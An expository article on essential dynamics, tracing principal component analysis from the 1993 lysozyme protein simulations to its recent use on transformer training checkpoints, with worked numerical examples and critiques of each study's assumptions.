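# Essential dynamics: from protein simulations to neural network training

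## Protein simulations, training checkpoints and principal component analysis

Essential dynamics is a method for studying a system that changes in many coordinates at once. It takes the system's trajectory, a time-ordered series of its states, and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which those states vary most. The analyst then follows the system's path along the few leading directions and ignores the rest. Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen introduced the name in 1993 for computer simulations of proteins. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the method, under the same name, to neural networks during training.

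### Molecular dynamics simulation

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a compact shape. Experiments such as X-ray crystallography generally yield one average structure, although the atoms never stop moving. Molecular dynamics simulation supplies the movement by calculation. Hollingsworth and Dror (2018), in *Molecular dynamics simulation for all*, describe the loop at its core: from the current positions of all the atoms, the program computes the force on each one, uses Newton's laws to update its velocity and position, and begins again. For an atom $i$ with mass $m_i$ and position $r_i$, the equation is

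$$m_i \frac{d^2 r_i}{dt^2} = F_i .$$

The force $F_i$ comes from a force field, a set of formulas for how atoms pull and push on one another. Spring-like terms keep each chemical bond near its natural length, so bonds in an ordinary simulation can stretch but never break. Other terms describe electric attraction and repulsion. Researchers fit the parameters to quantum-mechanical calculations and usually also to laboratory measurements, so the forces are approximate.

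The steps have to be very short, typically a few femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), or the calculation becomes numerically unstable. The shape changes that matter for a protein's function take nanoseconds, microseconds or longer. At two femtoseconds per step, simulating one microsecond takes 500 million steps. The first protein simulation, in 1977, covered 9.2 picoseconds for a small protein of 58 amino acids in a vacuum, according to *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process*. By 2018, Hollingsworth and Dror write, a single graphics processor could simulate a microsecond for a moderately sized protein and its surrounding water, about 50,000 atoms in all, in a few days.

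The program periodically saves a frame, which lists three coordinates for every atom. A frame of $N$ atoms is therefore a point in a space of $3N$ dimensions, and the simulation traces a path through that space. Analysts usually discard the water and often keep only one carbon atom per amino acid, in which case a protein of 200 amino acids gives frames of 600 numbers.

Those numbers combine two kinds of movement. One is the jitter of individual atoms, which have thermal energy and keep bumping into their neighbours. A folded protein is so densely packed that an atom moving alone soon stretches a bond or runs into another atom, which forces it back. The other is the movement of many atoms together, which in some cases meets little resistance. For example, where a flexible hinge connects two dense lobes, all the atoms of one lobe can swing together, opening or closing the cleft between the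 lobes while the distances inside each lobe stay almost the same.

The physics of a spring explains why such movements are large. If a direction behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$ at temperature $T$, the variance of the position along it is $k_B T / k$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. A direction a hundred times softer therefore has a hundred times the variance, and the protein travels about ten times as far along it. T4 lysozyme, an enzyme with two such lobes, is a well-studied case. Hayward and de Groot, in *Normal Modes and Essential Dynamics*, identify the largest variation in a set of its crystal structures as a closing of the lobes and the second largest as a twist.

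The spring is only a local approximation. Hayward and de Groot describe a protein's energy as a surface with many minima, separated by barriers of various heights. The spring formula works well over short times, while the protein moves around inside one minimum. Over longer times the protein moves from one minimum to another, which causes most of the large fluctuations. The motion is also chaotic, so a tiny change in the velocity of one water molecule can lead to a substantially different trajectory. Hollingsworth and Dror therefore advise running several simulations under each condition.

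### Training steps, checkpoints and outputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its output for an input $x$ and weights $w$ is $f_w(x)$. Training starts from random weights. In each training step, a program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in a direction that should lower it. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one of these steps.

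What the output looks like depends on the task. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The models that matter here are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A later version of the 2024 study, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, sets out the standard definitions. The transformer returns one number for each token in its vocabulary. These raw numbers are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

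$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If that was the first token, the loss is 0.41, and if it was the third, 2.41. A network that predicts quantities has no need of logits, since its output is simply the predicted number.

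A single output says little about a network, so researchers collect many. They choose a set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ once, run every checkpoint on the same set, and join the results into one long list, the output vector:

$$a_t = \big(f_{w_t}(x_1), \dots, f_{w_t}(x_n)\big).$$

If each output consists of $m$ numbers, the vector has $mn$ entries, so the checkpoint is a point in $mn$-dimensional space. Because the inputs stay the same, the point moves only when a change in the weights changes the network's outputs.

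*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers with 2.65 million weights that learn to work out a hidden linear rule from noisy examples, making 16 successive predictions per sequence. With 512 fixed sequences, the output vector has 512 × 16 = 8,192 entries. The researchers saved 2,203 checkpoints over 150,000 training steps, so one run becomes a path of 2,203 points in 8,192 dimensions.

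One can also analyse the weights instead of the outputs. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) examines this practice. The two analyses can give different results because a network's weights can change while its behaviour stays the same. For example, swapping two interchangeable units inside a network changes its list of weights but none of its outputs.

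### Principal component analysis

A few thousand points in three dimensions might form the shape of a tilted cigar. Each point has three coordinates, but its position along the cigar's length gives most of the information about its location. Principal component analysis finds this long axis from the coordinates alone, then finds the widest direction at right angles to it, and so on for each remaining dimension. If the cigar's cross-section is circular, it is equally wide in every direction, so the choice of second axis is arbitrary.

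The calculation begins with $T$ states $x_1, \dots, x_T$, each a list of $d$ numbers. (For a protein $d = 3N$; for a network it is the length of the output vector.) The first step is to find the mean state and subtract it from every state, which moves the centre of the cloud to the origin. The covariance matrix then records how each pair of coordinates varies together:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t, \qquad C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t - \bar{x})(x_t - \bar{x})^\top .$$

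An entry of $C$ is positive if two coordinates tend to rise and fall together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and near zero if they have no linear relation. The diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate. The formula can also be applied to several runs together, and *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to pool the training paths of many networks that start from different random weights.

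Now take any direction, in the form of a vector $u$ of length 1. The variance of the cloud along it is $u^\top C u$. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that maximising this quantity while holding the length of $u$ at 1 leads to the equation

$$C u = \lambda u .$$

A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of $C$. Multiplying it by $C$ stretches or shrinks it but keeps it on the same line. Its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along that direction. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue points along the long axis of the cigar, and the others, ranked by variance, are at right angles to it and to each other.

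Terminology differs between authors at this point. Jolliffe and Cadima reserve "principal component" for the new variables that result from the calculation, while Hoogland and colleagues use it for the eigenvectors. In the second usage, the one adopted from here on, a principal component is a fixed direction $u_i$. The position of the system along it at time $t$ is the component score,

$$p_i(t) = u_i \cdot (x_t - \bar{x}),$$

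and the explained variance of the component is its share of the total, $\lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$.

A case with two coordinates fits on a few lines. Suppose they are the horizontal positions of two atoms in the same lobe of a protein, each with variance 5 and with covariance 4 between them:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The first component is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, in which both atoms move the same distance in the same direction, and it explains 90% of the variance. The second is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, in which they move in opposite directions, and it explains the remaining 10%. If the first atom is 3 units to the right of its mean position in a frame and the second is 1 unit to the right of its own, the frame's scores are about 2.8 and 1.4. The variance of each atom alone does not show that they mostly move together.

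With thousands of coordinates the hope is that a handful of components will do. Keeping the first $q$ of them gives an approximation to every state,

$$x_t \approx \bar{x} + \sum_{i=1}^{q} p_i(t)\, u_i ,$$

and no other flat $q$-dimensional space passes closer to the points, if one measures closeness by the sum of squared distances. In the protein literature the space spanned by the few leading components is the essential subspace. The formula also runs backwards. A researcher can vary one score, hold the others at zero and watch the resulting protein move on a screen. For a network the same exercise yields a pattern of changes across the outputs, which is harder to picture.

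The number of saved states limits the number of components. Two points lie on a line and three on a plane, so $T$ states can vary in at most $T - 1$ directions. A single run of Carroll and colleagues has 2,203 checkpoints in 8,192 dimensions, so at most 2,202 components have any variance. They compute these components with a singular value decomposition, a factorisation that works directly on the table of mean-subtracted states and avoids writing out a covariance matrix of some 67 million entries.

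PCA gives directions and variances, which people then have to interpret. Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate this with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth, most or all of them from early mammals. The first component explains 78.8% of the variance, and all nine of its entries have the same sign, so they read it as overall size. The second explains 16.7% and contrasts the lengths with the heights and widths, so it describes an aspect of shape. The overall sign of a component is arbitrary, because reversing all the entries of $u_i$ gives an equally valid eigenvector. A score that rises over time in one software package may therefore fall in another.

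The calculation does not use time either, so shuffling the frames of a simulation leaves the covariance matrix and its components unchanged. The order matters only when the analyst plots the scores against time. Covariance also captures only linear relations, a limit that David and Jacobs stress for proteins in *Principal Component Analysis*. For example, one number, the angle of a swinging door, fixes the position of its handle, but the handle moves along an arc, so principal component analysis needs two components to describe its path.

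### The two trajectories side by side

Protein simulations and neural network training both produce a table of numbers with one row per saved state. Principal component analysis works the same way on both tables, although the systems that produced them have less in common.

| | Simulated protein | Network in training |
|---|---|---|
| One state | Positions of the atoms | Outputs on a fixed set of inputs |
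| Source of movement | Forces between atoms, plus thermal energy | Weight updates that reduce the loss |
| Usual starting point | A structure from experiment | Random weights |
| Length of a run | Millions or billions of steps | 150,000 steps for Carroll and colleagues |
| One principal component | A pattern of atomic displacements | A pattern of changes in outputs |

A protein at a steady temperature can return repeatedly to shapes it has already had. The spring formula depends on these returns. After enough of them, a large variance along a direction indicates that movement in that direction takes little energy. A training run starts from random weights and is meant to end at different ones, so a direction may have a large variance simply because the network moved along it once, from one end to the other.

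The coordinates also differ in origin. The molecule determines which atoms can be tracked, but the researcher chooses the inputs for a network, and a different choice produces a different space. Protein researchers have also had three decades to learn when their components recur in a second simulation and when a smooth curve that looks meaningful is due to chance. Which of their method's assumptions, and which of the lessons they learned from using it, still hold for a neural network in training?

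## How the 1993 lysozyme study separated large motions from small ones

Before 1993, most methods for finding the collective motions of a protein treated it as a system of springs. In *Essential Dynamics of Proteins*, Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen (1993) used this model only for the small motions. They tried this on lysozyme, an enzyme from hen egg white, and argued that one could study its large motions almost as if the small ones did not exist.

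### Springs around one energy minimum

Normal mode analysis needs no simulation. A program takes one structure and adjusts it until the net force on every atom is practically zero, which puts the protein at the bottom of an energy minimum. Close to the bottom, the energy rises roughly as a parabola in every direction. Let $x_i$ be the displacement of coordinate $i$ from the minimum, and $m_i$ the mass of the atom to which it belongs. The method uses mass-weighted displacements, $q_i = \sqrt{m_i}\,x_i$, and collects the second derivatives of the energy with respect to them in a matrix $F$. The normal modes are the eigenvectors of this matrix:

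$$F w_j = \omega_j^2 w_j .$$

In each mode $j$, all the atoms oscillate in step at angular frequency $\omega_j$. $\omega_j^2$ replaces the stiffness $k$ in the spring formula, so the slowest modes have the largest amplitudes.

Levitt, Sander and Stern (1985), in *Protein Normal-mode Dynamics*, applied normal-mode analysis to four proteins, using the angles of rotation about single bonds as coordinates. Between 1 and 3% of the modes produced 70% of the motion of the backbone, the chain that runs through the whole protein. In lysozyme, the slowest mode, with a period of 11.2 picoseconds, opened and closed the cleft where the enzyme binds its target. The paper showed, eight years before the 1993 study, that a few motions dominate and that they appear to be linked to function, two findings that later made essential dynamics attractive.

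The weakness of normal mode analysis was that it approximated the protein's energy as a parabola. Levitt and colleagues wrote that a simulation gives an approximate solution to the exact equations of motion, while normal mode analysis gives an exact solution to approximate ones. Gō, Noguti and Nishikawa (1983), in *Dynamics of a Small Globular Protein in Terms of Low-Frequency Vibrational Modes*, had already found where the approximation starts to fail. In pancreatic trypsin inhibitor, a small protein, most modes with periods shorter than about 0.7 picoseconds behaved like springs at room temperature, but the slower ones deviated to some extent. Unfortunately, the slower modes also determined most of the atoms' displacement. The three researchers described the protein's motion as fast harmonic (spring-like) vibrations on top of slow anharmonic motions that influence one another. This is close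 to the division that Amadei, Linssen and Berendsen later made.

### Covariance from a simulation

Quasi-harmonic analysis infers spring stiffnesses from the motion in a simulation. For a true system of springs, the covariance matrix $C$ of the mass-weighted coordinates and the stiffness matrix $F$ determine each other through $C = k_B T F^{-1}$, so one can measure $C$ and calculate the springs that would have produced it. Kitao (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis and Related Methods*, traces this connection to Karplus and Kushick, who in 1981 used it to estimate a molecule's configurational entropy, roughly the amount of variety in its shapes. Levy, Srinivasan and colleagues (1984), in *Quasi-harmonic method for studying very low frequency modes in proteins*, used it to find very slow modes of the trypsin inhibitor, with periods of around 30 picoseconds, in a simplified model that represents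 each amino acid by a single point. The simulation may cross from one energy minimum to another, but the analysis still describes the motion as a set of springs, with stiffnesses chosen to reproduce the overall spread.

Other researchers used covariances without turning them into springs. Ichiye and Karplus (1991), in *Collective motions in proteins*, compared which parts of the trypsin inhibitor moved together in different simulations. According to Amadei and colleagues, Ichiye and Karplus's matrix had one entry for each pair of atoms, the average inner product of their displacements. If one atom moves up every time another moves right, that entry is zero, even though the movements are perfectly linked. A matrix with separate entries for each atom's $x$, $y$ and $z$ coordinates keeps this information, and for $N$ atoms it has $3N$ rows and columns instead of $N$.

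In 1992 García published an analysis of crambin, a small protein, in water. Its collective motions jumped quickly between several centres rather than vibrating around one. In *A Comparison of Techniques for Calculating Protein Essential Dynamics* (1997), van Aalten, de Groot and colleagues, including Amadei and Berendsen, credit García with the first use in protein dynamics of the multidimensional fit that underlies essential dynamics. The 1993 lysozyme paper does not cite García's work. Gō's group did similar work. In *Effect of solvent on the collective motions in globular protein* (1993), Hayward, Kitao and colleagues ran principal component analysis on simulations of the trypsin inhibitor in vacuum and in water, assuming that each component behaves as an independent harmonic oscillator. In water the protein's path formed clusters in the plane of the first two components, which the group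 attributed to many local minima, whereas a harmonic oscillator has only one.

The covariance matrix and its eigenvectors were familiar tools by 1993. Amadei and colleagues list two differences between their method and normal mode or quasi-harmonic analysis. One is that they left out the atomic masses, because they wanted to know where the atoms move rather than how frequently they vibrate. Mass-weighting multiplies the displacement of a carbon atom by about 3.5 relative to that of a hydrogen atom, so leaving it out can change the components when the analysis includes all atoms. It makes no difference when the analysis includes only one carbon per amino acid, since these atoms all have the same mass.

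They also did not assume that the large motions are harmonic, or even independent of one another. They wrote that doing so would reduce a protein's mechanics to "uninteresting vibrations". The group later tested how much a single energy minimum can explain. *A Kinetic Model for the Internal Motions of Proteins* (Amadei, de Groot and colleagues, 1999) compared the ten leading components of a 1.2-nanosecond simulation with the ten directions of largest fluctuation around one minimum. The overlap was 0.50, where 1 means that the two sets of directions span the same space. Pooling the fluctuations around 20 minima raised it to 0.66, about as high as the overlap between the two halves of the simulation.

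### The procedure

Amadei and colleagues used two simulations of hen egg-white lysozyme, a 129-amino-acid protein different from the T4 lysozyme whose lobes close and twist. They ran one themselves, in vacuum at 298 kelvin for 1 nanosecond, and saved a frame every 0.5 picoseconds. Alan Mark supplied the other, which included 5,345 water molecules and ran at 300 kelvin. The team analysed this second simulation from 100 to 1,000 picoseconds, with a frame every 0.05 picoseconds, or about 18,000 frames.

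A protein in a simulation can drift and tumble as a whole, which has nothing to do with its internal motion. The researchers first removed this overall movement by matching each frame's centre of mass to that of the first frame, then rotating the frame until its alpha carbons (one backbone carbon atom per amino acid) lay as close as possible to those of the first frame. After this alignment, six directions, three of translation and three of rotation, have eigenvalues close to zero.

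They then calculated the mean structure and covariance matrix for the alpha carbons in vacuum, the alpha carbons in water, and all the protein's atoms in water. The alpha carbons give 129 × 3 = 387 coordinates, and the full set gives 3,792. Finding the eigenvectors of a 387 by 387 matrix took 24 seconds of computing time. The all-atom matrix took 20.4 hours on the same machine, which helps explain why so many later studies use only alpha carbons.

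The last steps were to rank the components by variance and to divide them into two groups. If $u_i$ is the $i$-th component and $n$ the number of components in the essential subspace, every frame becomes

$$x - \bar{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i\, u_i + \sum_{i=n+1}^{3N} s_i\, u_i .$$

The scores $\xi_i$ are the essential coordinates, and the scores $s_i$ are the rest. Amadei and colleagues give no formula for $n$, the number of essential coordinates. They judged it from the size of the eigenvalues and from how the scores changed over time.

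### A few broad components and many narrow ones

In the water simulation, the first 20 of the 387 alpha-carbon components accounted for 90% of the total positional fluctuation (the sum of all the variances). In the all-atom analysis, it took the first 35 of 3,792. The paper's conclusion describes the essential subspace of lysozyme as less than 1% of the original space. By the 90% measure, that is true of the all-atom analysis (0.9%) but not of the alpha-carbon analysis (5.2%). The percentages differ partly because most of the additional atoms are attached to the backbone and largely move with it, so they add many dimensions but few new large motions.

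The researchers checked this similarity by taking the leading all-atom components, keeping only the entries for alpha carbons, and comparing the result with the components from the alpha carbons alone. The first eight matched. The researchers also reported that the alpha carbons made up about 20% of the length of an all-atom component, although they are only 10% of the atoms, and concluded that the large motions mainly involve the backbone. This inference works only if "length" means squared length. If every atom moved equally far, the alpha carbons would have 10% of a component's squared length but 32% of its ordinary length, so 20% of the ordinary length would be less than their share.

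Besides variance, the 1993 study used the shape of the distributions to separate large motions from small ones. For each component, it compared how often each score occurred with a Gaussian curve of the same mean and variance. In both the alpha-carbon and all-atom analyses, all the non-Gaussian distributions were among the first 10 components. The evidence is visual. The paper shows plots for components 1 to 10, 20 and 50, and reports no statistical test. Variance and shape also give different cutoffs. In the alpha-carbon analysis, components 11 to 20 are needed to reach 90% of the fluctuation, but the shape of their distributions groups them with the small motions.

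The calculation makes any two components uncorrelated over the trajectory, but they can still depend on each other. For example, a point moving around a circle has uncorrelated horizontal and vertical positions, but knowing one narrows the other to two values. Amadei and colleagues looked for such dependence by plotting pairs of all-atom scores against each other. The plots of components 1 and 2, and of 2 and 3, covered a smaller area than independent motions would have filled, so the forces along these components are probably coupled. The plots of components 1 and 50, and of 20 and 50, filled almost the whole area. This pattern fits the proposed division, in which the large motions influence each other and the small ones move independently.

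In water, the first five components produced a large movement around the active site. Along the first component, the entrance to the cleft flexed, including five of the amino acids that help to bind the substrate (the molecule on which the enzyme acts). The two amino acids that carry out the reaction, at positions 35 and 52, stayed rigid. The study suggested that this motion might affect how the substrate enters and how the products leave. According to Hayward and de Groot, the method was called "essential dynamics" because the leading modes seemed essential for function.

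In vacuum the large motion was mostly in the strand at one end of the chain, and the movement near the active site was absent. Amadei and colleagues concluded that vacuum simulations are unsuitable for studying biologically relevant motions. Their study can't establish this, because it had only one run of each kind and the vacuum run also used a different force field, in which dipoles replaced full electric charges. The normal mode calculation by Levitt and colleagues had no water molecules either, yet its slowest lysozyme mode opened the cleft. The result does show that the leading components depend on the simulation setup, even for the same molecule at nearly the same temperature.

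### Why a constraint produces a small eigenvalue

Amadei and colleagues wanted to interpret a component with a tiny variance as a physical constraint, a direction in which the protein's structure prevents movement, although it could be just a statistical leftover. The first appendix of their paper gives half of the justification for the physical interpretation.

Its starting point is a set of $P$ quantities that hardly change. Each is a function $G_i$ of the coordinates and stays within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of zero in every frame:

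$$|G_i(x)| \le \varepsilon, \qquad i = 1, \dots, P .$$

For a stiff bond, $G_i$ could be the current length of the bond minus its normal length. The next premise is that $G_i$ is nearly linear over the range in which the protein moves, so that its tangent at the mean structure can stand in for it:

$$|G_i(\bar{x}) + \nabla G_i \cdot (x - \bar{x})| \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $\nabla G_i$ is the gradient, the direction in which $G_i$ changes fastest. The value at the mean structure, $G_i(\bar{x})$, also has to lie within $\varepsilon$ of zero, because for a linear function it is the average of values that all do. Subtracting it gives

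$$|\nabla G_i \cdot (x - \bar{x})| \le 2\varepsilon .$$

In words, the protein barely moves along the gradient. Now multiply the covariance matrix by that gradient, with angle brackets for the average over all frames:

$$C\,\nabla G_i = \big\langle (x - \bar{x})\,[\nabla G_i \cdot (x - \bar{x})] \big\rangle .$$

The factor in square brackets is at most $2\varepsilon$, so the whole product shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. A vector that gives zero when multiplied by $C$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. If there are $P$ independent constraints of this kind, $P$ eigenvalues will be close to zero.

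For example, if a stiff rod joins the two atoms with eigenvalues of 9 and 1, their covariance rises from 4 to, say, 4.99, and the eigenvalues become 9.99 and 0.01. The small eigenvalue belongs to the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, in which the distance between the atoms changes. The gradient of the constraint points in this direction.

The argument depends heavily on linearity, as the door handle shows. If the handle is 1 metre from the hinge and the door swings 10 degrees to either side, the handle moves only 1.5 centimetres along the direction the door points at mid-swing, so the tangent is a good substitute for the arc. If the door swings 60 degrees to either side, the handle moves 50 centimetres along that direction. The door is still rigid, but the handle's position no longer has near-zero variance along any fixed direction in the plane of the swing. Amadei and colleagues say that some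 curved constraints of this kind remain inside the essential subspace.

The proof shows that a linear constraint leads to a small eigenvalue, but a small eigenvalue does not necessarily come from a constraint. A protein might be able to move a long way in some direction once it has crossed an energy barrier. If it did not cross the barrier during the simulation, that direction will look just like a constrained one.

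Some later evidence supports the physical interpretation. Van Aalten and colleagues compared the components of two proteins with different folds, using 57 alpha carbons from each. The two sets of components were more alike than two sets of random directions. They thought this was probably because the proteins share many constraints, which is plausible, since all proteins have the same type of backbone.

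### Why the essential coordinates might move on their own

Most directions are narrow, but they can be ignored only if small movements in them do not change the forces on the large motions. The second appendix argues that they do not, provided the small motions are independent and Gaussian.

The argument assumes equilibrium. At temperature $T$ the probability of a state then depends only on its energy $V$, and since changing from atomic coordinates to component scores is just a rotation of the axes, the rule has the same form in both:

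$$p(\xi, s) \propto e^{-V(\xi, s)/k_B T} .$$

The next step is to expand the energy around $s = 0$ and stop at the squared terms. In general the coefficients of this expansion could depend on $\xi$. For example, a side chain might have less room when the cleft is closed than when it is open. At this point the simulation comes in. It yielded scores $s_i$ that looked like independent Gaussians with variances $\lambda_i$, and Amadei and colleagues infer that the coefficients do not depend on $\xi$ after all:

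$$V(\xi, s) \approx V(\xi, 0) + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i>n} \frac{k_B T}{\lambda_i}\, s_i^2 .$$

No term in this formula contains both $\xi$ and $s$, so the forces on the essential coordinates don't depend on the small ones. The probability of the essential coordinates is proportional to $e^{-V(\xi,0)/k_B T}$. Each remaining direction acts as a spring of stiffness $k_B T/\lambda_i$.

One complication remains. The atoms have different masses, so a force along one component can also accelerate the protein along another. The appendix deals with this by choosing new axes for the small motions, such that the masses no longer link them to the essential directions. With $M_\xi$ for the mass matrix of the essential coordinates, the result is

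$$M_\xi\, \ddot{\xi} \approx -\nabla_\xi V(\xi, 0) ,$$

which is Newton's equation again, for $n$ coordinates instead of $3N$. It becomes exact only in the limit of infinitely stiff springs. The authors hoped to simulate proteins in the essential subspace alone and left that for later papers.

The inference from Gaussian scores to an energy without mixed terms is the weakest step in the argument. The Gaussian shape gives it some support. If the stiffness of a narrow direction changed as the cleft opened and closed, its scores over the whole run would be a mixture of a wide Gaussian and a narrow one, with a sharper peak and longer tails than a single Gaussian. The plots show no obvious sign of that. But two scores can each be Gaussian, have zero correlation and still depend on each other. Ruling this out requires looking at scores jointly, and the paper shows only two pairs that include a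 narrow component.

The equation of motion also leaves out the water. A protein in solution is slowed by the water molecules it pushes aside, and they also push on it at random. Hayward and colleagues measured this friction for the trypsin inhibitor in the same year. It was strong enough to overdamp all motions with an effective period longer than about 1.4 picoseconds, meaning that after a displacement they would return slowly to the centre without swinging past it. The large motions are the slow ones, so the missing friction matters most for them.

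### Leading motions that had not reached equilibrium

Amadei and colleagues also noticed in their plots that some scores had not reached their equilibrium fluctuation by the end of the run. This happened in both the alpha-carbon and the all-atom analysis, and only among the first 10 components. It was a problem because the theory starts from a protein in equilibrium, and the second appendix uses that assumption from its first line, but the assumption held least well for the motions the method was meant to find.

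This weakens the argument from the distributions. According to the paper, a motion that is independent, harmonic and already equilibrated should have a Gaussian distribution. Any other shape means that at least one of these conditions has failed, but does not show which. If a score drifts slowly from one side of its range to the other and the simulation stops there, its distribution can have two humps or a flat top even if the energy is a perfect parabola. The non-Gaussian plots alone therefore do not prove that the leading motions are anharmonic. García's jumps between centres and the 1999 comparison with single minima strengthen the case.

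The evidence is stronger for the small motions. They went back and forth many times in 900 picoseconds, so their variances and Gaussian distributions had time to settle. Amadei and colleagues define the essential subspace as what remains after removing these near-constraints, so it may be fairly well determined even if the order of its components, and how far the protein travels along each, are still uncertain. Researchers later tested this with longer and repeated simulations.

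The paper makes modest claims about time and about other proteins. It states that the division into two subspaces remains valid over several hundred picoseconds, and that the lysozyme findings "presumably" apply to other globular proteins, which are compact and roughly ball-shaped. The researchers had also looked at two other enzymes, thermolysin and a relative of subtilisin, and promised the details for a later study. They tied the essential subspace to one folded conformation, and warned that a major change to another folded shape might alter the subspace and that unfolding would add dimensions to it.

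## How the method was rebuilt for network outputs

Researchers began applying essential dynamics to neural networks about thirty years after the lysozyme study. Hoogland and colleagues credit *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) with starting this line of work on transformers, under the name trajectory PCA. In networks with up to 13 billion weights, the training path turned sharply in the plane of the first two principal components.

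The first version of *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, in February 2024, gave the method the name "essential dynamics", taken from protein research. Hoogland and colleagues also pointed to neuroscience, where researchers run the same analysis on recordings of many neurons at once. Hoogland's team used more checkpoints than Olsson's team had, and the sharp turn became a smooth bend, because a bend looks like a corner when only a few points along it are plotted.

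*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* aims to divide training into stages without deciding beforehand which abilities to test. In-context learning means getting better at a task from examples in the input while the weights stay the same. The loss often falls smoothly while a network acquires such an ability, so the change may not be visible in the loss curve alone.

### From checkpoints to curves

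The analyst starts with one output vector $a_t$ per checkpoint, always for the same inputs. These vectors become the columns of a data matrix,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} a_{t_1} & a_{t_2} & \cdots & a_{t_T} \end{pmatrix},$$

which has one row per output and one column per checkpoint. The components $u_1, \dots, u_v$ are the leading eigenvectors of $AA^\top$. Projecting each output vector onto them gives the component scores $p_i(t)$. Up to here the calculation is almost the same as for a protein, with outputs in place of atomic positions.

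Hoogland and colleagues then smooth the scores with a Gaussian kernel. This replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, where the weights fall off with distance in time along a bell curve:

$$\gamma_i(t) = \frac{\sum_s K_\sigma(t-s)\, p_i(s)}{\sum_s K_\sigma(t-s)}, \qquad K_\sigma(h) = e^{-h^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

A larger $\sigma$ averages over a longer stretch of training. The researchers smoothed the scores because they wanted to measure how sharply the path bends, and noise would swamp that measurement. For their language model, $\sigma$ grew from 50 at the start to 160 at step 30,000, in units the paper does not specify. Finally, they plotted each score against the training step and against every other score.

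### Five checkpoints and two inputs

A network with a single numerical output, tested on two inputs A and B, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose five checkpoints give these outputs:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output on A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Output on B | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Score on component 1 | −2.83 | −1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Score on component 2 | −1.41 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

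The mean outputs are 2 and 3. After subtracting them, the covariance matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.7 & 1.3 \\ 1.3 & 2.7 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 4 and 1.4. The first component, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, is the direction in which both outputs rise together, and it explains 74% of the variance. The second, $(-1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, is the direction in which B rises and A falls, and it explains the other 26%. The first score climbs steadily. The second climbs until the third checkpoint, turns, and ends where it began, so a plot of one score against the other is an arch.

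The top of the arch, at the third checkpoint, is where the two outputs were changing at the same rate. Output B rose faster before that checkpoint, and output A rose faster after it. Neither output shows an event there. Both were rising, and each rose by exactly 2 between the second and fourth checkpoints.

The example also shows why subtracting the mean matters. Without it, the first direction becomes roughly $(0.58, 0.81)$ and accounts for 92% of the total squared length. This direction is within two degrees of the mean output $(2,3)$, so it mainly reflects where the points are and reveals little about how the network moved.

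Hoogland and colleagues call $AA^\top$ the sample covariance matrix. This is correct, up to a constant factor, only if the data are centred, and they list no centring step. They may well have centred the outputs, since standard PCA software does so automatically. Their language model's score on the first component was 109 at one point in training and −31 at another. This change of sign fits centred data better, because without centring the first component could point towards the mean, and scores along it would tend to have the same sign.

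Smoothing has a milder effect. Replacing each score on the second component with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's lowers the top of the arch from 1.41 to 1.06. Real turns become lower and rounder, and a turn that lasts only a few checkpoints can disappear.

### The two transformers of 2024

Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to two small transformers. One predicted the next token in text from a subset of the Pile, a large public collection. It had two layers and used only attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens. The other solved linear regression problems. Each of its sequences contained eight examples, each made up of four input numbers and the result of applying a hidden linear rule to them, with some noise added. The network had to predict each result from the examples before it.

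| | Language transformer | Regression transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3,355,016 | 51,717 |
| Training steps | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Fixed inputs | 10,000 tokens, each from a different sequence | 1,024 sequences |
| Length of output vector | 10,000 | 81,920 |
| Checkpoints analysed | Not stated (5,000 saved) | 5,000, evenly spaced |
| Explained variance of three components | 56%, 15%, 7% | 65%, 8%, 5% |

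For the language model, the team saved a checkpoint every 10 steps but used only every tenth one for most analyses, which would leave 500. As the paper writes it, the output vector contains a single logit for each of the 10,000 chosen tokens. The analysis therefore follows a small sample of the model's behaviour, since keeping the logits for all 5,000 vocabulary entries at each chosen token would have produced vectors of 50 million numbers.

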